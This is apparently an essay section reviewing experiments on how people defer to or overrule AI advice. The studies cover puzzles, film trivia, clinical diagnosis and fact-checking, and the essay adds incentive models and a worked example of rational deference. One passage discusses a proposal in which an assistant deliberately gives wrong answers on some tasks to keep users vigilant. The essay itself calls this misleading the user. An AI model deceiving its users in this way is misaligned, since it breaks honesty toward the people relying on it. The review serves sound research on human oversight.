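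The results on joint accuracy conflict with Dell'Acqua's main finding. The 60% adviser made people significantly better at finding the truth, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The 20% adviser made them worse if they didn't know its accuracy. Participants were barely better than chance by themselves, so making less effort could reduce their accuracy only slightly. We would also expect this result from the model when effort often fails.

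*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance through bids. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

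People responded to accuracy, as premise 3 requires, but weakly. Someone who took the tool's record at face value and cared only about the expected payment would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on their group. That is a drop of 20 cents across the three groups, but actual bids dropped by six cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. The experiment didn't measure whether they would have checked the diagrams.

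In both experiments, the quality of the advice stayed the same while people were using it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) lowered it partway through a task. Performance fell sharply before partly recovering, so people who had grown used to good advice did adjust.

The same paper includes an art task in which the AI gave misleading advice on five trials and correct advice on 19. On the misleading trials, accuracy fell from a baseline of 51% to 34%. In a similar test with dermatology professionals, it fell from 51% to 44%. The people who best resisted the misleading advice about art tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of what looks like vigilance is therefore a general reluctance to take advice, which will put these people at a greater disadvantage as the advice improves.

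### Rare mistakes

All of these algorithms were wrong far more often than the 1% rate that makes checking so unrewarding in premise 2. Research on rare mistakes is more indirect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked financial figures that another model had drafted. It was told how often the drafts were wrong and could look up any of nine lines in a company's accounts. In 96% of reviews it looked up all nine lines or none. It switched from none to all at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%. That resembles the cut-off in Dell'Acqua's model, although a language model's behavior is weak evidence about people's.

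The AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one. People may be less dependable. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of their targets when the targets were rarer. In one of the studies, they missed more than half the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. If an assistant's mistakes are like those targets, a better assistant's mistakes would be harder to spot because they are rarer, even for someone who is still looking. The labellers weren't checking an AI's work, so this is only an analogy, but it would add to the effort of checking in premise 2.

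### Paying people to stay awake

Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. His recruiters did have an incentive, but it rewarded effort less when the algorithm was better. Suppose an employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct answer and the algorithm is wrong with probability *p*. Extra effort pays only when the recruiter catches a mistake, so effort that raises the chance of catching one by ten percentage points earns 0.1 × *p* × *R* per answer on average. To keep that amount the same as with a 75% accurate algorithm, the employer has to make the bonus two-thirds larger with an 85% accurate one and 25 times as large with a 99% accurate one.

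Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this, building on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. If pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the algorithm's error rate approaches zero. More elaborate bonus schemes can slow this growth but can't stop it. This result formalizes the inevitability view, at least for people who care only about pay and effort.

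To get around this problem, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the assistant give wrong answers on a small, random share of tasks to which the employer already knows the answer, and pay a bonus for catching them. People know that such tasks exist but not which ones they are. The reward for effort then depends on how many wrong answers the employer plants rather than how many the assistant would produce by itself, so effort can stay the same however good the assistant becomes.

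Planting errors is a change in assistant behaviour, so premise 6 fails in this model. The change is unattractive because the assistant must deliberately mislead its user now and then, and somebody must know the right answers in advance. That may suit a company that pays people to label data, but the office worker with her contract clause has no one to plant the errors or pay the bonus. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon would prefer a milder approach, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to check.

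More effort also doesn't necessarily go where it is useful. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestion without first attempting the problem themselves, both on problems where people outperformed the AI and on problems where the AI outperformed them.

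## Reasoning puzzles answered with a chatbot that is often wrong

Dell'Acqua's algorithms were all at least as accurate as the recruiters who used them. If people also defer to a chatbot that is no better than they are, then deference doesn't require the AI to actually be more capable, and premise 1 needs rewording.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this question with 1,372 participants. The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

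Each participant answered seven puzzles, and most could chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

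The chatbot was right about half the time, so it was hardly better than the people consulting it. They still scored slightly higher than the unaided group, with about 51% correct overall. The difference in confidence was larger, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for the unaided group, and confidence wasn't detectably lower among people whose chatbot was wrong more often.

In press accounts, people accepted either 73% or about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The paper reports 79.8% for the first experiment and 73.2% for all three combined, including people whom Shaw and Nave paid for accuracy. Both figures exclude the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. With those included, people in the first experiment adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it had one to give.

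Even that overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites 2023 results on 150 such puzzles, in which people without help gave the tempting answer 55% of the time. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they didn't measure scrutiny directly. A participant who wrongly worked out that the ball costs ten cents, and then read the same answer in the chat, would count as having surrendered.

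The fall in accuracy is a better measure of over-reliance. Accuracy was 14 points lower with a faulty chatbot than with none. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, accuracy fell by 27 points on the puzzles where they did. So about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one, and only that third is clearly over-reliance in the strict sense.

### Who followed the chatbot

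In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Participants with the limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than those without it (50% of puzzles, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75%). The limit mainly made it harder to correct a wrong answer. People who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one about 18% of the time without the limit, but only 6% with it.

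About a third of the participants in that experiment opened the chat once or never, and they did about as well as people without a chatbot. So having an assistant available doesn't make everyone use it. But these participants also reported trusting AI less, so they may have seen a smaller gap between its ability and their own.

Across the three experiments, trust in AI was the strongest predictor of whether someone followed a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds of following it were about four times as high with each additional standard deviation of trust. They were about half as high with each additional standard deviation of "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and lower still with each additional standard deviation on a short reasoning test. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so their ratings may partly reflect what they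 had just done. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who scored low on need for cognition were also easier to persuade, which gives some support to that result.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions without a built-in tempting answer. The questions were about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people had probably written little about online, and the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions each, and participants could decline to answer any of them.

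In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the chatbot and 6% when they could consult it. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Share of all questions | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
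|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People without the chatbot answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly, so those who deferred to it were relying on a machine less accurate than they were. People with the chatbot gave fewer right answers in total, so it didn't just fill gaps in their knowledge. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it.

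The study doesn't represent the questions people usually ask or the answers they would get from the best current models. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The study also doesn't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were usually right.

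### Beliefs, reasoning and convenience

Participants in the puzzle experiments had good reason to expect right answers from the chatbot, even though it was wrong at least half the time. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* cites 2023 results in which ChatGPT running GPT-4 solved 96% of the puzzles and people solved 38%. The participants' belief that ChatGPT was much better than people at the puzzles was therefore reasonable for ChatGPT in general, but wrong for the version they used.

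People also carry opinions of an AI from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each of 30 questions, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

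A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher. Some of this might reflect general optimism about AI. But when Biswas and colleagues left the earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimates on the next, and general optimism can't explain that.

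Participants also revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, requires. A higher estimate made them more likely to let the AI answer, while confidence in themselves made them less likely to. Someone who has seen ChatGPT do well with her emails may therefore keep much of that trust when it answers logic puzzles, even after several mistakes. In the first two puzzle experiments, participants didn't learn which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

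There is less evidence on fluency, because the puzzle and film experiments didn't vary how well or how confidently the chatbot wrote. Studies of displayed reasoning come closer to testing it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something relevant that the AI didn't, and were told so. They agreed with the AI 77% of the time when it gave no reasoning, 81% when it gave brief reasoning and 82% when it gave extensive reasoning. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people accepted more of an AI's answers when they saw an AI-written explanation as well as the source document. The first effect is only four or five percentage points, but both effects come from the assistant's behaviour, which developers can change by choosing whether to display reasoning.

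Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, offer an explanation but have no experiment of their own to support it. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes a chatbot look like it has a mind, and so could take over a judgment. But people don't defer to everyone who has a mind. They must also think that the chatbot knows better than they do. On this account too, deference depends mostly on the gap people perceive between the chatbot's knowledge and their own.

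Convenience matters even when people don't need a more capable machine. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56. On the easier tasks, people used a chatbot 38% of the time, although a separate group had predicted that they would use one only 20%. These tasks took about 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without it. Across all the tasks, people expected AI to save them 56 seconds on average, but it saved about eight. People who had to use the chatbot for two tasks then chose it for 45% of the next ones, compared with 28% for people who had worked alone.

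Yu and colleagues conclude that AI saved no meaningful time or effort on these tasks, but their data on effort are less clear. When they randomly assigned people to work with or without the chatbot, those with it reported less mental effort (1.7 compared with 2.4 on a seven-point scale). People may have used it because it felt easier, even when it was slower. Not all of this use was deference, since some participants only wanted to check their own answers.

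In Marcoccia's Study 4, film fans were shown the advice automatically. "I don't know" answers became about as rare as in Study 3, where people had to click for advice, so having to click evidently did little to protect their judgment.

### Was it a mistake to defer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the film advice can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what the user can know, and participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the chatbot would get wrong. Shaw and Nave more cautiously write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy with a statistically superior system. The deception makes both experiments poor evidence that people are foolish to trust chatbots, but better evidence about perceived capability,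 because it separates what people believe about a chatbot from what it can do.

*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reviews doubts about whether the puzzles measure people overriding a first impression in the moment, partly because the classic ones have become so familiar. Shaw and Nave adapted their puzzles, but a chatbot that repeats a person's own first guess is still unusually easy to believe. In the film experiments, online participants received a base payment of 30 pence and may not have cared much about details such as the colour of a turtle. That would help explain why so few checked, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Shaw and Nave found similar behaviour in people who worked in private cubicles in a laboratory.

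Premise 1 is that the assistant is more often right than its user. These experiments suggest that people will defer even if the assistant only *seems* to be right more often, or perhaps if it just seems easier to use. Deference may therefore become common while assistants are still mediocre. A developer could try to correct users' beliefs, for example by having the assistant display how uncertain it is, but that would reduce deference only when people overestimate the assistant. If it really is much better than they are, an accurate belief gives them a reason to defer.

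### What payment and feedback changed

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when people consulted the chatbot | 20% | 42% |
| Right advice followed, when people consulted the chatbot | 88% | 92% |
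| Correct without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Correct on all puzzles with the chatbot available | 50% | 63% |

With pay and feedback, people were more discerning. They rejected twice as much wrong advice as people who had neither, and followed slightly more of the right advice. But they were also much better at the puzzles without help. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without pay or feedback and by about 19 in the other group, so there is no sign that it did less harm to people who had them. These comparisons are rough, because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Participants with pay and feedback solved 64% of the puzzles alone, while the chatbot was right half the time, yet they still followed most of its wrong answers. Since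 they all received both pay and feedback, it is unclear which of the two helped.

In the film experiments, paying participants for accuracy without giving them feedback helped a little. In Study 3, paid participants with the chatbot asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They also gave more right answers and admitted ignorance more often, but did both much less than paid participants without the chatbot. Under the payment rule, the average participant with the chatbot would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents without it. Someone who always said "I don't know" would have lost nothing.

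Incentives are therefore a partial remedy at best. Ten or 20 cents is a weak incentive, and larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation might do more. But payment, like accountability in the flight simulators, isn't part of how the assistant behaves, so it wouldn't count against premise 6 even if it worked.

An assistant could provide the feedback itself only if somebody already knew the right answers, as with a puzzle or a school exercise. The office worker with the contract clause may not find out for years, if ever, whether the explanation was right. Even with immediate feedback, if the assistant erred only once in a hundred answers, the other 99 would encourage her to trust it without checking.

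## Doctors and fact-checkers who overrule a more accurate program

People in the puzzle and film experiments followed a chatbot that was no better than they were. People also overrule programs that are better than they are, which should be rare if a gap in ability were enough to make people defer.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference works and search engines, while the other half had only the usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

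The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial doesn't show that the doctors read the right answer and rejected it. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds and gave it the whole case, while the doctors had no training in prompting and could use it as little as they liked. A doctor who asked GPT-4 about one symptom may never have seen the answer it would have given for the full case. The scoring may also favour a model that writes out every supporting and opposing finding over a doctor who is short of time.

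Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), removed part of this problem. In the winter of 2024–25, they gave the same six cases to 70 doctors and told them to paste each full case into a specially instructed version of GPT-4. It analysed the case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each diagnosis. Some doctors saw its analysis first, while others had to write their own answers before seeing it.

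| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

This time doctors did benefit, and neither group was detectably worse than the AI alone. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Fourteen of these 43 doctors never discussed a case with the AI, but all 14 changed some of their answers.

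Everett and colleagues credit the assistant's design, since the model alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. If they are right, the assistant's behaviour changed how much doctors followed an equally capable model, which contradicts premise 6, although here it made them follow the model *more*. However, no group in the trial used the ordinary chatbot. The 75% also comes from the first answers of doctors who then saw the AI's analysis, so the 82% reflects a second look at each case as well as the AI's help.

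Ordinary GPT-4 can also help doctors. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment and testing in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

All three trials used GPT-4, an old model now. A study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in Science in April 2026, compared a language model with doctors, partly on real emergency-room records. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. This is evidence that the model was better at diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether doctors who could consult the model would accept its answers.

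### Fact-checkers who search less and still disagree

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements derived from Wikipedia were true. Everyone saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, so nobody could miss good advice by failing to ask for it. GPT-4o had no internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates so that about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding.

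Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at another $20, and they learned the truth after every statement.

They were right 73.5% of the time. Someone who never read the statements and just went by the AI's number would have been right 73.3% of the time. Going along with an AI probability of *x* is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). When *x* was 50%, that would have been no better than a coin toss, and people did better, getting 62% right. But when *x* was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had gone along with the AI.

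Someone who combined the evidence correctly would do at least as well as the AI on average, because she could always use its estimate. The participants must therefore have given the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence. This reduced their accuracy only modestly. They were right about 79% of the time on statements to which the AI gave an average probability of 81%.

The same people made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements that it marked as certainly true than on statements that it put at 50%. Part of that difference is probably because statements that are easy for an AI are often easy for people too. A second stage with 2,000 new participants helps separate that from the effect of seeing the AI's probabilities, because it hid them for some statements. When people could see the probability, they spent seven seconds less per statement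 if it was above 75%, four seconds less if it was below 25%, and only one second less in between. They also consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%.

People can search less because of the AI and still give it too little weight, because deciding how hard to look is separate from deciding how much to trust what they find. Suppose a fact-checker sees the AI's estimate that a statement is 80% likely to be true and decides that a quick search will do. She finds a page that seems to contradict the statement and answers "false". She searched less carefully because of the AI's estimate, then overruled it based on that search.

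Premise 3 holds in this experiment, because people checked less when the AI was more likely to be right. But they didn't simply adopt its answer. Searching less also did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own evidence would have pointed to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often overall, and 2.7 points less often on statements that the AI put below 25%.

### Overrating oneself or underrating the program

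People could give the AI too little weight because they underrate it or overrate their own judgment. The fact-checkers were overconfident. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's view of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points.

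Agarwal and Moehring had earlier found nearly the reverse among professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They gave about the right weight to their own evidence but far too little to the AI's predictions.

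A simple formula makes the difference easier to see. Let *x* be the probability the AI gives, *s* the probability that the person's own evidence suggests, and *p* the person's final judgment. In terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false,

odds(*p*) = odds(*x*)ᵇ × odds(*s*)ᶜ

If true and false are equally likely at the start and the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule sets both *b* and *c* to 1. A *b* below 1 means the person underweights the AI, and a *c* above 1 means she overweights her own evidence. The table uses the values that Agarwal and colleagues report for each experiment and applies them to an AI that gives a probability of 80%.

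| | *b* | *c* | Judgment if own evidence is neutral (50%) | Judgment if own evidence suggests 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 80% | 63% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 75% | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 59% | 41% |

In the last column, someone using Bayes' rule would side with the AI, but the fact-checkers and radiologists would both overrule it. The fact-checkers accept most of what the AI tells them when they have no evidence of their own, while the radiologists barely change their judgments. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation remains a guess because the two experiments also differed in the task and the AI.

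Moehring told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy in an interview that people also fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A person can therefore be too resistant to the AI when it disagrees with her and too reassured when it agrees. Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information the person isn't already looking at, which would change how the assistant behaves.

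Everett's trial shows how an assistant can make the overlap worse. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the AI had instructions to disregard them. When the AI answered first, the figure was 3%.

A fact-checker who overrates her own search and a radiologist who underrates the AI both think the AI's advantage is smaller than it is. Their resistance is therefore evidence mainly against the claim that a *real* gap in ability is enough to make people defer.

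### Combinations that do worse than the machine

The second stage of the fact-checking experiment compared several ways of dividing the work. In one, people saw only one of three probabilities, which roughly meant "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true".

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's exact probabilities | 72.3% |
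| People, with one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

People were useful, since the two best arrangements both left some statements to them. But almost all the benefit came from splitting the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the statements they still handled added 0.2 points, which could be chance. Making the probabilities less precise had no detectable effect on accuracy or effort, although vaguer advice can help in Dell'Acqua's model.

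Other experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with this stronger performer, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was the stronger one and to do better when the people were. It also did worse on decision tasks, while results were more promising on tasks that involved creating something.

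If people had always deferred to the more accurate program, they would have matched it. They did worse, so they must have overruled it sometimes, and on balance this hurt the results. But they also did better than people without AI, so they must have taken some of its advice. The typical result is partial deference, which fits poorly with the view that a more capable AI inevitably makes people defer to it. It also gives little reason to hope that human oversight will improve a machine's decisions.

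### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

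By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. They were estimating things such as a person's weight from a photograph or the future rank of a pop song.

The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail. People's preference for the algorithm also shrank when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, many of them experienced, also rejected a lot of good recommendations. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner,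 than for tasks that seem objective.

On this account, doctors are likely to resist the machine's advice because they are experts comparing it with themselves, while someone who asks a chatbot about a detail in a film they barely remember will probably accept its answer.

The fact-checkers fit this pattern less well. They saw the AI err on about a quarter of statements but still gave its probabilities roughly the right weight. This may be because the AI gave probabilities rather than verdicts. An 80% probability that a statement is true isn't clearly a mistake if the statement turns out to be false, whereas a flat "true" is. If so, an assistant that reports its uncertainty might prevent some aversion as well as some over-reliance, but the experiment didn't compare probabilities with flat answers.

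### Does resistance fade?

Someone who thinks deference is inevitable could reply that people resist a new machine only until they get used to it. GPT-4 was less than a year old when the doctors in Goh's study tried it, and 16% of them had never used it. Participants in the early flight simulations stopped watching a steady system within about 20 minutes.

The evidence from the newer experiments is thin. In Goh's study, doctors who used GPT-4 more than once a month scored five points higher when they had it, while those who used it less scored half a point lower. This fits the reply, but the uncertainty on the five-point gain runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of 16. Everett's doctors were more familiar with AI than Goh's and benefited more from it, but they also used a differently designed assistant. After the session, 99% of them said they were open to using AI for complex clinical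 reasoning, up from 91%, but they had volunteered for a study of AI, and the question measured what they said they would do rather than what they did.

The fact-checkers are a better test over a short period, because they learned after each statement whether they and the AI had been right. They got faster with practice, but their accuracy at any given AI probability hardly changed. Feedback on 30 or 40 statements didn't teach them to stop overruling a confident AI. But the median participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, and months of use might have a different effect.

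Many clinicians have resisted formulas for decades. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules predict patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians do. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000 and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average, yet many clinicians still preferred their own judgment. But using a formula usually meant collecting and entering data, which is more work than trusting one's instincts. Asking a chatbot is less work, so resistance to formulas may not predict how people will respond to an adviser that is both better and more convenient.

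If people don't change, overruling the machine will hurt accuracy more as the machine improves. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, on a sample of 5,000 statements. With web search, it judged 86.4% of them correctly. The true figure may be higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. People who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 points below the AI alone. With GPT-4o, the same calculation puts them slightly ahead of the AI.

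The researchers recruited no new participants for this. They assumed people would respond to a given probability from the new model as others had responded to the old one in 2024, an assumption that contradicts the reply.

The calculation also suggests that people could lose decisions without becoming more deferential. Under the most accurate arrangement, people would decide 45.5% of the statements with GPT-4o, but only 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving every statement to the newer model would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points, so an employer who cared only about accuracy and cost could stop asking the fact-checkers, however unwilling they were to defer.

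## What a rational user should do with an adviser who is usually right

The fact-checkers lost accuracy by overruling a confident AI, and many people in the puzzle experiments lost accuracy by following a faulty one. Neither result shows how much a sensible person would defer, but a thought experiment with made-up numbers helps to work that out.

Suppose the office worker has to answer many yes-or-no questions about contracts, such as whether a clause is enforceable. On her own she is right 70% of the time. Her assistant is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers.

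They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. She is right and the assistant wrong in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%. So they disagree in 32% of cases, and she is right in about 11% of those. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, they disagree in about 30% of cases, and she is right in about 2% of those.

If the user sides with the assistant in every disagreement, her accuracy rises to 95%, from the 70% she would get by always siding with herself. So she doesn't have to be lazy or gullible to defer.

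### When reviewing an answer pays

She could also read each answer and reject only the ones that look wrong to her. Say she rejects a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *c* of the correct ones. With a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so she gains 0.05 × *w* and loses 0.95 × *c*. Her review raises accuracy only if

*c* / *w* < 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

She must reject correct answers less than 1/19 as often as wrong ones, or less than 1/99 as often with the 99% assistant. If she catches 70% of the wrong answers, she must reject fewer than 3.7% of the correct ones, or 0.7% with the better assistant. If she just goes by her own opinion, she rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones, far more than either limit allows.

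She also can't reject more than ten answers in a hundred without becoming less accurate than the adviser, because only five are wrong and most of her rejections would be mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prove the general rule in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. If an adviser's accuracy is *a*, anyone who follows a smaller share of its recommendations than 2*a* − 1 will be less accurate than the adviser, however well she chooses which ones to reject.

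| | 95% assistant | 99% assistant |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 32% | 30% |
| She is right when they disagree | 11% | 2% |
| The assistant is right when they agree | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| Rejections of correct answers must be rarer than those of wrong ones by a factor of | 19 | 99 |
| She must follow at least | 90% | 98% |

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a user who can't tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones still becomes more accurate on average by following its advice more often. So in an experiment that measures only accuracy, an explanation could seem to improve people's judgment when it only made them more likely to follow the advice.

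All this leaves out the effort of reviewing, which made checking less worthwhile in Dell'Acqua's model.

Her own opinion is still useful because it shows her where to look further. The assistant is wrong in 11% of their disagreements, and she has no better evidence than that without outside help, so suppose she sends every disagreement to a lawyer.

By checking only the answers she disagrees with, the lawyer would find 70% of the assistant's mistakes. She would check about nine answers for each mistake found, compared with 20 if she chose answers at random. With the assistant that is right 99% of the time, she would check about 43 instead of 100. So a disagreement is often a good reason to get a third opinion, even when it doesn't justify overruling the assistant. But this works only if she forms an opinion before she reads the answer.

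### What changes the result

The result doesn't depend much on the mistakes being independent. Even if she were right every time the assistant was wrong, she would be right in only 14% of their disagreements. If they both tend to get the same hard questions wrong, she will be right in fewer than 11%.

It matters more that she is surer of some answers than others. By Bayes' rule, she should overrule the assistant when the chance that she is right, judged before she sees its answer, is higher than the assistant's accuracy. Say she is 99% reliable on one question in ten and knows which ones. If she trusts herself on those and the assistant on the rest, accuracy rises from the assistant's 95% to 95.4%. With an assistant that is 99% accurate, she would gain nothing. Overconfidence could easily wipe out such a small gain, as the fact-checkers' "definitely false" answers suggest.

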